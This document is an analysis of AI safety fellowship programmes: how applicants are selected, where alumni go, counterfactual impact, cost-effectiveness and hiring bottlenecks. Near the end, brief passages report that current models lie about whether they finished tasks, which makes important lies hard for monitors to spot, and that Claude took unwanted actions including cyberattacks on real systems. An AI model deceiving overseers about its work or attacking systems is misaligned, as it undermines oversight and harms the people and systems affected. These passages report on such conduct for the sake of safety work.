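Low figures like these could also mean that the ratings measure performance poorly. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, but a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in all four. Mentors who like a fellow's work seem to give higher ratings on everything. Mentors also rate people they chose themselves, and one mentor's 7 may be another's 8, a difference that no application form could predict.

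Fellows' average rating has stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 since cohort 6.0, but the share rated 8 or higher rose from 25% in cohort 8.0 to 40% in 9.0, the highest of the four cohorts. The rise could be due to better selection, more generous mentors, or a change in how MATS calculated the overall rating that year. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* is therefore too firm in concluding that partial central review in cohort 9.0 brought no visible improvement and that the quality of fellows probably depends more on who applies than on how MATS chooses.

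Experienced researchers also find it hard to predict who will do well. One senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

### References from people in the field

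In summer 2026, 250 applicants named a referee at an AI safety organisation. Mentors ranked 19.6% of them, compared with 7.2% of other applicants, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* The next largest gap was for referees who were academics in AI or machine learning. Mentors ranked 11.3% of applicants who named one and 7.1% of those who did not.

Among applicants who reached stream review, having a referee at a safety organisation predicted mentors' choices only slightly better than guessing (AUC 0.57). People with such a referee have usually worked or studied in the field already, so they might have stood out even without the reference.

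A reference from someone at a safety organisation is also weak evidence of how well a fellow will do. In cohort 9.0, mentors gave the 32 fellows with such a reference an average rating of 7.65, and the other 54 an average of 7.31. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that the reference did not help predict mentors' ratings once the central reviewers' grades were taken into account. Fellows with a reference from an AI academic, which helped applicants in summer 2026, were rated lower than the rest, averaging 7.18 against 7.67. With fewer than 90 fellows, neither gap is reliable.

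MATS nevertheless recommends showing reviewers more prominently which applicants have a referee at a safety organisation. This is hard to justify on MATS's own figures. Reviewers would learn little new about an applicant's research, and people without contacts in the field, including many who live far from Berkeley and London, would find it harder to get in.

### Why weak correlations don't show that selection is useless

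Mentors rate only the applicants who got in, which makes any selection method look worse at predicting performance than it is. The correlation between selection scores and mentors' ratings weakens when the data include only people who scored high, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose eight people apply for four places. The table shows their application scores and how well each of them would perform if admitted, with 8 the best:

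| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Performance | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Across all eight applicants, the correlation between score and performance is 0.76. The programme admits E, F, G and H, the four best performers, who average 6.5. The four it turns away would have averaged 2.5. But the organisers can observe only the performance of those they admit, whose scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 were followed by performances of 6, 8, 5 and 7, a correlation of zero. If the organisers concluded that the score was worthless and chose at random next time, they could expect an average of 4.5.

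MATS admits about one applicant in 18, so its data have the same gap. The coding test leaves even less variation to compare, since one applicant put the average mark at 540 out of 600. Someone who gets in with a weak coding mark has usually impressed a mentor in another way, perhaps with unusually good research. Such people may do as well as the strong coders or better, which would lower the correlation between coding marks and performance among fellows and could even make it negative.

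None of this shows that the coding test works, because a useless test would also give a correlation near zero. So far, MATS has no evidence that the test identifies better researchers. To find out whether it does, MATS would have to admit some low-scoring applicants at random or follow the later work of applicants it rejected. Following rejected applicants is cheaper, but it can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of having been a fellow.

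### Two student groups that checked their own scores

Organisers of student fellowships in effective altruism had this argument several years earlier. The fellowships were reading and discussion courses with no research, but they also had more applicants than places, and organisers scored applicants to decide whom to admit.

The group at Yale interviewed applicants, added up their marks on several criteria and admitted roughly the top 15. It later ranked the fellows by how involved they became, from those who dropped out to those who went on to run the group. Over four rounds in 2019 and 2020, the correlations between interview score and involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. Some people who had barely got in became leading members. The group decided to admit everyone above a basic standard where it could.

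Critics attributed this to range restriction. The organisers could partly answer that objection, because in the spring rounds they had interviewed only 22 people for about 15 places and so had turned few away. The small numbers are a bigger problem. For spring 2020, the 95% interval ran from −0.67 to 0.66, so interviews might have predicted performance well, not at all, or in the wrong direction. The organisers' better argument was that interviews took a lot of time and, after four rounds, there was still no sign that they helped.

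A similar group at the London School of Economics (LSE) had too few staff for individual interviews, so it put applicants in video calls in groups of four to six. They discussed an article, estimated a number such as how many piano tuners work in London, and argued about a difficult moral trade-off while a facilitator took notes. The group rejected about 60% of applicants. The total application score explained about 35% of the variance in fellows' overall performance, a measure that combined their involvement with the quality of their contributions to discussions.

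At LSE, almost all of the useful information came from the group interview. Fellows who scored one standard deviation higher in this interview did about 0.74 standard deviations better in the discussions. Written evidence of altruism, open-mindedness, commitment or career prospects did not predict overall performance. As at Yale, the total score did not predict how involved people became, though LSE measured involvement only during the fellowship.

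The LSE study covers one small group over one term, and facilitators may have judged the same people in both the interview and the discussions. The result still makes sense, because the interview was a short version of what fellows did during the term. Yale used a conversation to predict whether a student would still be turning up a year later, which depends on many other things in the student's life.

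The closest equivalent of LSE's interview for a research fellowship is a small piece of research, which some programmes ask applicants to do. Applicants to Astra's empirical track get five hours to form hypotheses on a set topic, run experiments and prepare a presentation. One MATS stream sets a task that takes about 12 hours. These are probably fairer tests than a coding exam, but they take far more of an applicant's time.

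### Acceptance rates at other programmes

Most programmes do not publish full figures, so several of these rates are estimates:

| Programme | Share accepted | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | About 18–20% | Estimate; varies widely by project |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% | Unsigned analysis of MATS's records |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 4.6% | 26 participants from 571 applications |
| Pivotal | Around 3% | Pivotal's own typical figure |
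| Anthropic Fellows, autumn 2025 | At most 1.6% | Estimate |
| ERA | About 1% | One successful applicant's recollection |

Pivotal puts the acceptance rate for programmes like its own at 1–5%. Introductory courses are much easier to get into. ML Safety Scholars admitted more than a fifth of its applicants, and BlueDot's 2022 alignment course made offers to about three quarters.

A lower acceptance rate does not necessarily mean a higher standard, since a short application form attracts more casual applications than a long one. Acceptance rates also make the field look harder to enter than it is, because the same people apply to several programmes. If the same 1,000 people apply to five programmes with 50 places each, every programme accepts 5% of them, but up to 250 people, a quarter of the applicants, can get a place.

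A Pivotal staff member guesses that acceptance rates across the field have changed little in about two years, because the number of places has grown along with interest. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. But ARENA has become harder to get into. It accepted nearly 10% of applicants in autumn 2025 and less than half that share the following summer, with about the same number of places.

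### What applying costs

MATS estimated that the first form for summer 2026 would take one to two hours. People who get further spend much longer. One applicant who kept a record of seven applications in 2025 and 2026 spent 22 hours on MATS: 4 on the general form, 13 on questions for particular streams, 2 on the coding test and 3 on a work test. MATS did not make an offer. The same person got into ERA after three and a half hours and into Astra after about 17, including the two-hour coding test already taken for MATS. All seven applications took about 61 hours.

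Another applicant spent 35 to 40 hours on the autumn 2026 round and got in. They spent more than half of that time on applications to nine streams, about 4,500 words in total, and eight of the nine rejected them. They had no machine-learning experience on their CV and scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently a low mark. They now advise others to apply to three to five streams and write better answers.

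Two people's accounts give a rough idea of how much time applicants spend, not an average. In summer 2026, 678 people reached stream review at MATS and got no offer. If each spent 20 hours applying, the total was about 13,600 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work. Some of that time was useful practice, and people can reuse essays, references and sometimes test results in other applications.

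Long applications also affect who applies. Pivotal offers a calculator that weighs the expected benefit of applying against the time it takes. In one of its examples, a professional with a 10% chance of success would give up £16,000 in salary for a £7,500 stipend and career benefits worth £10,000 to them. They would gain £1,500 by getting in, so applying is worth £150, plus £10 that the calculator adds for what people learn by applying. If their time is worth £60 an hour, a two-hour application (£120) is worth making but a three-hour one (£180) isn't. A student with little income to lose would apply either way. Pivotal has since shortened its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

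One reader objected that many applicants are looking for a new position and could spend the time on another application, perhaps one with better odds, and that repeated rejection wears people down. Some rejected applicants may leave the field, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all the letters invite people to apply again. Nearly half recommend BlueDot, which is little use to someone who has already taken its courses, and several give no advice.

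Other organisations tell rejected applicants more. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including one for people who narrowly missed a place and one for overqualified applicants, whom it invites to teach instead. MATS sent one applicant who reached the third stage long comments on their work test, many of them written by a language model. Most other rejected applicants can't tell from the rejection whether they came 127th or 2,000th.

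## Where participants go afterwards and how much the programmes change

According to MATS's 2026 figures, 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active. MATS advertised the same percentages in autumn 2025, so the 2026 figures probably come from the same count.

MATS does not say how many people graduated before 2025, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. In autumn 2025 it counted a little over 450 researchers, including 98 from that summer's programme and about 80 from the winter programme that ended early in 2025. Subtracting those two groups leaves around 270 people, which would mean some 215 alumni working in safety or security and 27 co-founders. MATS's total had grown to 631 by September 2026, so the percentages cover fewer than half of its fellows.

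Readers can easily miss the cut-off date. Eric Dhan, who works at MATS, included it in a mailing for the summer 2026 round, but MATS left it out of a forum announcement for the same round. The announcement gave the 80% alongside a total of 446 fellows, so a reader would conclude that about 357 alumni worked in the field.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a count by an outsider, reached a similar result. It examined 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal, and found around 80% still in AI safety. About 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier laboratories outside the safety teams. The author worked quickly, used AI tools to extract the data, had no formal definition of AI safety work, and calls the results "directional". The profiles come only from people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field have less reason to do.

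In the same data, about 11% of participants did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA. More than one programme can therefore count the same person among its successes.

### What the missing answers could hide

MATS's most detailed public evidence on careers is a 2024 survey, reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil [a forum name], Gil and colleagues, 2024). Seventy-two alumni of the first four programmes answered, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or AI control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. Together they make up the 78% that MATS reports as working on alignment.

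A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, so 85 did not answer. The 78% corresponds to 56 people. The share among all 157 depends on what the other 85 were doing:

| Share of non-respondents working on alignment | Total working on alignment | Share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 36% |
| 39%, half the respondents' rate | 89 | 57% |
| 78%, the same as respondents | 122 | 78% |
| All | 141 | 90% |

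Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field are often less willing to answer a survey about it, so the true share was probably below 78%. A larger programme with the same response rate would have the same problem, because the uncertainty comes from which participants answered.

Looking up where alumni work avoids much of this. When a reader asked how many worked at frontier laboratories, MATS replied that it was separately researching each person's employer, which is usually public. If the later 80% figure comes from that research, it is better evidence than the survey, but MATS has not published the method or a breakdown by employer.

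About five months after its spring 2024 extension, MATS heard back from 18 of the 36 fellows. Eleven of them (61%) worked full-time on AI safety. Three had no job or other paid position, which MATS called a partial failure to prepare them for life after the programme. Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier laboratory, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and did. One fellow did join a laboratory, but in a technical job outside safety.

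These fellows finished in 2024, so the 80% figure includes them. Some may have found safety jobs by the time MATS counted. A third of those who answered were doing independent research, which often depends on short-term grants, so others may have left the field since.

### Hiring from the Anthropic Fellows

Anthropic can report hiring more directly than MATS because many of its fellows go on to work for Anthropic itself. According to Blockchain News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program*, Anthropic announced in December 2025 that 40% of its first cohort had joined the company full-time and 80% had published their work as papers. Anthropic had planned for 10 to 15 people in that cohort, which would mean four to six hires and eight to twelve people with papers.

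The later figures are somewhat lower but cover many more people. Across all fellows up to autumn 2026, the publication rate was over 65%. Anthropic also says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. The publication rate may have fallen partly because recent fellows have had less time to finish their papers.

Anthropic's researchers supervise fellows for months before the company decides whom to hire, so a job offer is good evidence that they rate a fellow's work highly. It is weaker evidence that the fellowship enlarged the field, because Anthropic might have hired some of these people anyway and would presumably have filled the other posts with someone else. People also dispute whether safety work at a frontier laboratory reduces risk.

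### Who would have entered the field anyway

A programme's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts a placement as growth in the field only if the person would not have got the job without the programme and nobody equally good would have filled it instead.

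Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 fellows go on to work in AI safety, but 60 of them would have done so anyway. The programme has then brought 20 people into the field. If 10 of those take jobs that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled, the field has gained 10 researchers, although the programme's placement rate is 80%.

The gap is likely to be large at the most selective fellowships, because they choose people who already have research experience and want to work on safety. Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023–24 fellows at MATS what they might have done that winter instead. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor (24%), ahead of a job at a technology company outside alignment (21%), and 13% named independent alignment research with a mentor. Fellows could give several answers, so between 24% and 37% might have been doing alignment research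 anyway.

Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, has defended the programme on similar grounds. He thinks the right comparison is with junior researchers who apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there. He also says many rejected applicants are very proficient and cannot find anything better. If he is right, an extra place at MATS is valuable, but it may matter little which of several good applicants gets it.

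Programmes can also help by getting people into the field sooner. Someone at MATS has described this as the programme's main goal, and added that some alumni would not have been hired without MATS. If 60 fellows each start a safety career six months early, the field gains 30 years of work, even if all of them would have entered eventually. A placement rate measured years later does not show this benefit.

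### What alumni think made the difference

In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS combined the two answers in its summary, so the 78% may include many who said only "possibly". 10% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Only 8% thought it had made the publication much better.

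Just over half of the survey's respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Forty-nine per cent said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them career capital that employers could recognise. Only 8% said it had not helped them get through the hiring rounds.

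A few alumni described downsides. A former machine-learning engineer said they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another felt afterwards that they had no place in the AI safety community, and their interest in it slowed. A third would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. MATS clearly had a counterfactual impact on that person, but the impact may have been harmful.

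MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The unsigned analysis of MATS's records lists what they thought had helped them:

| How MATS helped | Mentions |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional contacts | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

According to the analysis, contacts and a stronger CV "dominate the list", although skill comes first. This conclusion makes more sense if the CV, contacts and references are counted together, since they then have 75 of the 126 mentions. But one person may have chosen all three, so the total does not show that more people valued them than valued skill. Respondents were also mainly the engaged and successful alumni, a limitation acknowledged in the analysis. The figures on their employers contradict each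 other and cannot show where people work.

According to the 2024 survey, 63% of alumni met a collaborator at MATS. Alumni can report this fairly reliably, but they are less able to judge what an employer would have thought of them without the programme.

### Two attempts to count the people a programme added

BlueDot followed up its 2022 alignment course by checking former participants' online profiles and surveying them. Of the 342 people it admitted, 18 were working on AI safety at the start. By early 2024, 123 (36%) were working on it more or less full-time.

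BlueDot took credit for only part of the increase of 105. Of these people, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or had made no plans, and BlueDot estimates that they would not be in the field without the course. These 20 are 6% of those admitted, at a cost of about £7,500 each.

The true number could be higher or lower. Some of the 85 might have given up on the idea without the course. Some of the 20 might have found the field anyway, because ChatGPT came out that November and interest in AI safety grew quickly.

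Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside assessment commissioned by the camp, gives a similar share. Researchers traced 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online. They found that 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project itself. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

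The survey answers gave a much wider range, from 1.6% to 17%. Four of the 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. The rate falls to 1.6% if nobody else among the 249 people surveyed would have said so. Arb Research settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence. By contrast, 17 of the 24 respondents (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it, so a placement figure from the same survey would have been about as high as MATS's.

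Two of Arb Research's directors had taken part in the camp, although a colleague did the study independently. The method also misses people whose safety jobs do not lead to publications, and includes some who would have started publishing without the camp. The assessment puts the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher, though its more extreme assumptions give $6,000 and $60,000.

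MATS has published no comparable estimate. The grants for its summer 2022 cohort came to about $32,500 per fellow. Each additional researcher would therefore cost about $160,000 if one fellow in five would otherwise have stayed out of the field, and about $650,000 if one in twenty would have. MATS graduates are usually further along than people who have finished a BlueDot course, so a higher cost could still be worthwhile.

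### Studies that could settle more

All these estimates lack a comparison group. Simply comparing fellows with rejected applicants would overstate the programme's effect, because fellows had stronger applications to begin with.

Comparing people close to a cut-off avoids much of this problem. If a programme admits everyone who scores 70 or more, applicants with 70 and 69 are probably almost equally able, but only those with 70 get in. A sudden difference in later careers at the cut-off is then probably due to the programme. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design.

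MATS had such a cut-off in summer 2026, when roughly the 600 highest-scoring applicants advanced to apply to individual streams. But it would make a poor test because only about a tenth of the applicants just above the line got a place, judging by how many with similar scores mentors went on to rank. If the fellowship turned two of the roughly ten fellows among a hundred such applicants into researchers who would otherwise have done something else, nobody could distinguish the effect from chance. MATS also advanced some applicants who scored below the line.

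The 63 ranked applicants placed on a waiting list at the end of the process offer a better comparison. MATS could compare the last people each mentor accepted with the next people on the same list. It already has their applications, and many of their later jobs and papers will be public. Some people on the waiting list will have joined Astra or another fellowship, so the result would show what MATS adds over the available alternatives rather than over no programme.

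A lottery would be even more convincing. Suppose MATS gave its strongest applicants places as usual, then filled the remaining 30 places by lottery from 60 people whom mentors considered about equally good. If 24 of the 30 winners and 18 of the 30 losers were working in AI safety two years later, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, or six additional people. With so few applicants, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to 43 points, so the programme might have had no effect. Repeating the lottery over three cohorts with the same results would narrow the interval to between 7 and 33 points.

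MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it could recruit enough people within a year, but it would still have to wait for their careers to develop. The draw would reduce quality only slightly if mentors really could not tell which applicants in it were stronger. Mentors might object to losing some of their choice, and applicants might object to being rejected by chance, although many are already rejected without being told why.

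No AI safety training programme appears to have published results from an admissions lottery or a comparison of applicants just above and below the cutoff. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* likewise found that nobody had run such a study. ARENA has looked at its borderline applicants but has not published the analysis. Even a good study of this kind would show only whether fellows would have entered the field anyway. To find out whether someone equally good would have filled their jobs, researchers would have to ask employers about the candidates they turned down.

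### Organisations that alumni founded

Founders create new jobs, so they are less likely than employees to take a job that someone else would have filled. MATS says its alumni have started more than 30 initiatives, including the research organisation Timaeus and the companies Leap Labs and Theorem. The best known is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, took part in MATS and has said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

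Hobbhahn knows how Apollo began, so this is better evidence than most answers in an alumni survey. But AI Safety Camp can also claim some credit for Apollo. The camp's organisers count two of Apollo's founders and four of its staff among their alumni, and former participants named Apollo as a project they had pursued with people from the camp. The organisers also count a founder of Leap Labs among their alumni.

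Both programmes may have been necessary, the first to introduce the founders to the field or to each other, and the second to give them time to develop the idea. But a funder who adds up the two programmes' achievements would count Apollo twice. The same happens with individuals. In a comment on the Arb Research assessment, one researcher described leaving a job to join AI Safety Camp, taking AGI Safety Fundamentals at the same time, and then attending MATS and its extension. All three programmes could include this person in their results.

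A few successful organisations may also account for much of a programme's impact, which an average placement rate does not show. If MATS led to Apollo's founding and had no other effect, it might still have been worth its early budget. This assumes that Apollo's funders had no equally good use for the money they gave it.

### A model of cost-effectiveness

The Center for AI Safety tried to put teaching programmes and research grants on one scale. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The scientist works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (resistance to hostile inputs). For each participant, the model calculates:

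QARYs = S × A × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral adds up research over the 60 years after the programme begins. S is the expected value of the participant's role compared with a research scientist's. A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1. A is research ability compared with the average in machine learning. The programme's benefit is the difference between the result with it and the result without it.

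In the Center's simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, with a career that would start in two years and last 58. The programme would lead them to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each participant therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so all ten add 11.6, or 58 per million dollars.

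In this example, research in 2080 is worth as much as research today. The full model reduces the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, because early researchers have more influence on a small field. That discount lowers the result from 58 QARYs per million dollars to about 2.9.

The full model gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
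| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for school pupils | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Funding a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

In the two rows on direct funding, one scientist seems to do 84 years' work in one year because the model assumes that this scientist is ten times as able as the average and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Together, these assumptions give 100 QARYs before the discount and a small productivity adjustment are applied. A funder who could not find such a person would get far less.

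ML Safety Scholars did badly in the Center's model mainly because the Center assumed that the programme would only slightly change what its students later worked on. The Center did not observe this, and it describes most of the model's assumptions as first guesses. The model cannot solve the counterfactual problem, because it needs the counterfactual as an input. One reader asked the Center to show which inputs came from evidence the programmes had gathered and which came from the Center's own views.

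Relevance has the largest effect. According to the Center, switching between two plausible views about which research matters could change a programme's final impact a thousandfold. The time discount greatly changes the absolute results but mostly doesn't change the ranking, because the programmes produce researchers at similar times. The exception is the student group, which comes first under a very high discount and joint last under a very low one because it includes doctoral students, who can contribute soon.

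One of the people who wrote the AI Safety Camp assessment used the same measure in a discussion with readers. He first assumed that each additional researcher cost $30,000 and did ten years of work, which gave 333 QARYs per million dollars. A reader then pointed out the 20% discount, which reduces ten years to about four and a half. He applied it, assumed that only half of the new researchers would become scientists, and got about 75. He added that a three-year delay before they started work would halve the figure again.

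## Mentors, jobs and research topics as limits on the pipeline

Estimates of the cost per additional researcher assume that people who finish a programme can find somewhere to do research. They need an employer or a funder, and usually someone senior to supervise them. If either is scarce, programmes can train more people without adding researchers.

### Why doubling the places may change nothing

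Suppose 1,000 people finish introductory courses in a year, and 400 of them are good enough for a fellowship. Fellowships have 200 places, and three quarters of the fellows finish ready for a research job. Employers have 80 such jobs. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens when one stage doubles in size:

| Change | Good enough for a fellowship | Fellows | Ready for a job | Hired |
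|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 200 | 150 | 80 |
| Twice as many course graduates | 800 | 200 | 150 | 80 |
| Twice as many fellowship places | 400 | 400 | 300 | 80 |
| Twice as many jobs | 400 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Twice as many jobs and places | 400 | 400 | 300 | 160 |

Doubling the courses or the fellowships adds no researchers, while doubling the jobs adds 70. Ten posts then stay empty because the fellowships have become the limiting stage, so more fellowship places would help.

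Extra places can also do some good while jobs are scarce, since employers could pick the best 80 of 300 people instead of the best 80 of 150. But 220 trained people would then have no research job, compared with 70 before.

The stages also affect each other. A senior researcher who mentors fellows has less time to supervise new staff, so more fellowships can lead to fewer jobs. But some fellows start organisations. If three of the additional fellows did so and each hired ten people, the field would gain 30 jobs.

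*AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) gives growth rates that suggest the pipeline is narrower at its later stages. Applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year from prospective fellows and 2.2-fold from prospective mentors, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. Over three years, those rates would multiply fellows' applications by almost six and researchers by about two. Kidd does not explain how he counted researchers. Many of the extra applicants may also not be good enough for a place, so the gap is an upper limit on how much talent the field is turning away.

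The way people move between fellowships suggests that they are working their way up to MATS more than queueing for jobs. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside count of fellowship alumni, 21.5% had done more than one. MATS alumni were about twice as likely to have done another fellowship before MATS as after it, while for ERA it was the other way round. If people were simply waiting for jobs, MATS alumni should go on to further fellowships about as often as ERA alumni, but they do so much less often.

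### What employers lack

MATS has twice asked employers whom they need. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reports on 31 interviews that MATS held in winter and spring 2024 with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. It distinguishes Iterators, who run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda, from Connectors, who create new agendas, and Amplifiers, who manage people and projects. According to MATS, safety teams at frontier laboratories and organisations with fewer than ten staff most needed Iterators. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most needed Amplifiers, perhaps because their founders could no longer manage everyone themselves.

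John Teichman of MATS held another 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. By then, technical organisations mainly described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even with money to hire, they could take on only a few juniors per senior researcher before the quality of supervision fell. They therefore looked for people who could set their own direction and contribute immediately, which shut out many promising juniors. A few larger organisations had enough supervisors but were limited by internal caps on headcount.

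Employers who need to avoid a bad hire want to know how someone works. The employers Teichman interviewed trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a reputable colleague, more than publications or job interviews. One dismissed academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some suggested that mentors write a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence at the end of the programme.

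They disagreed about how long they needed to observe candidates. Some found three-month projects too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many candidates. Shorter trials would help employers choose, but employers would still need someone to supervise the people they chose.

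Programmes can have more willing mentors than they can use despite the shortage of supervisors, while their graduates struggle to find permanent posts. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Mentoring a MATS fellow takes an hour or two a week for a few months, with a research manager's help, and MATS pays the fellow, whereas an employer has to fund a salary and may have to supervise the person for years.

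Some gaps are hard for any outside programme to fill. Frontier laboratories employ people to build safety research into their products. A change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. This work takes years of software experience, and the laboratories mostly give it to engineers they already employ. In governance, employers wanted people who had worked in government and knew how policy is made, which candidates cannot learn from reading alone. Teichman's interviewees suggested shared codebases for technical fellows and placements in congressional offices or agencies for governance fellows.

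Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, drawn from fewer interviews on governance than on technical work. MATS also has a stake in the findings because it trains the people it asked about. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, MATS said it had not checked but thought the three types were still useful. MATS has still acted on the findings. Its *Find your fit in AI safety research* advertises a winter 2027 track for founders and people who run programmes, on the grounds that "the bottleneck is increasingly organizational".

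### Whether AI agents replace juniors

The employers MATS interviewed in 2025 thought AI agents were raising the standard juniors had to meet. Senior engineers noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told it what to fix, but juniors often accepted the code, and someone had to rewrite it later. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as agents took over more of the daily experiments.

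This is awkward for MATS, which by Kidd's account mainly places its fellows as Iterators. Someone who starts an introductory course now may need a year or more to reach a first job, and by then employers may want something else.

Commenters on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by a staff member at Coefficient Giving, disagreed about what programmes should do. One expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028 and would already give less priority to the early stages of training, because newcomers would have too little time to become better researchers than the AI. Another replied that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research, and doubted that newcomers need five years' experience, since able people can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

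Employers' experience with coding supports the first commenter more than the second, because the people who got the most from agents already knew enough to correct them. But the employers also assumed that people would still choose what to try, and the automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study already did some of this. Employers who stop hiring juniors would also worsen their own shortage, since today's juniors would otherwise become supervisors. That matters less if AI can soon do the supervising, which is another reason the two commenters' forecasts lead to such different advice.

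### Graduates who join frontier laboratories

Frontier laboratories have the money to hire many people, and critics object that safety programmes supply staff to the companies that create the risk. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd estimated that about 2% of MATS alumni worked on capabilities (making AI more powerful) at frontier laboratories. Another 22% did safety work at for-profit companies, which include start-ups as well as laboratories. The outside count gives a higher figure, 4.5%, for non-safety jobs at these companies, but not all of those jobs are capabilities work. Few alumni seem to have openly left safety for capabilities work, so most of the argument is about those who do safety work for a company.

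Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure thinks much of this work has done harm. He argued that so many safety researchers now work at the laboratories that a lot of people feel pressure to understate the danger. He also doubted that their applied work had achieved much, since he considered Kimi K2, a Chinese model, about as well aligned as Anthropic's models. He offered no measurements to support either claim.

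Another critic asked why scarce charitable money should go to training staff for very rich companies. The critic also thought that the laboratories largely determine what counts as prestigious in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that the main funder's views were close to Anthropic's. A programme that depends on both the laboratories and that funder may come to favour work the companies like, without anyone intending it.

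A third commenter had helped recruit people at workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 2018 to 2020. The clearest effect this person remembered having was on a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety, left saying they would work on it, and a few months later joined OpenAI to work on capabilities. One case is little evidence of how often this happens. But recruiters who influence someone's career in a few conversations have little idea what that person will do next, and Kidd agreed that the companies MATS alumni join today might look like bad choices later.

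Kidd's defence is that the companies are growing two- to threefold a year whether or not safety researchers join them. He does not think this growth is good, but he would rather have more people working on safety at Anthropic and at the maker of Kimi than fewer. One commenter explained how even routine safety work could help. Current models lie so often about small things, such as whether they finished a task, that a monitor cannot easily pick out the lies that matter. If developers trained away the everyday lies, the remaining ones would stand out. The commenter also admitted that this would make AI companies look more careful than they are and might prevent some minor accidents that would have served as warnings.

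Some of this work is also difficult to do anywhere else. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team investigates why Claude took unwanted actions, including cyberattacks on real systems. The team examines the model's internal activations, which outsiders cannot do when the weights are secret. Lindsey is describing his own team's work, but the incidents were real and their causes needed to be investigated.

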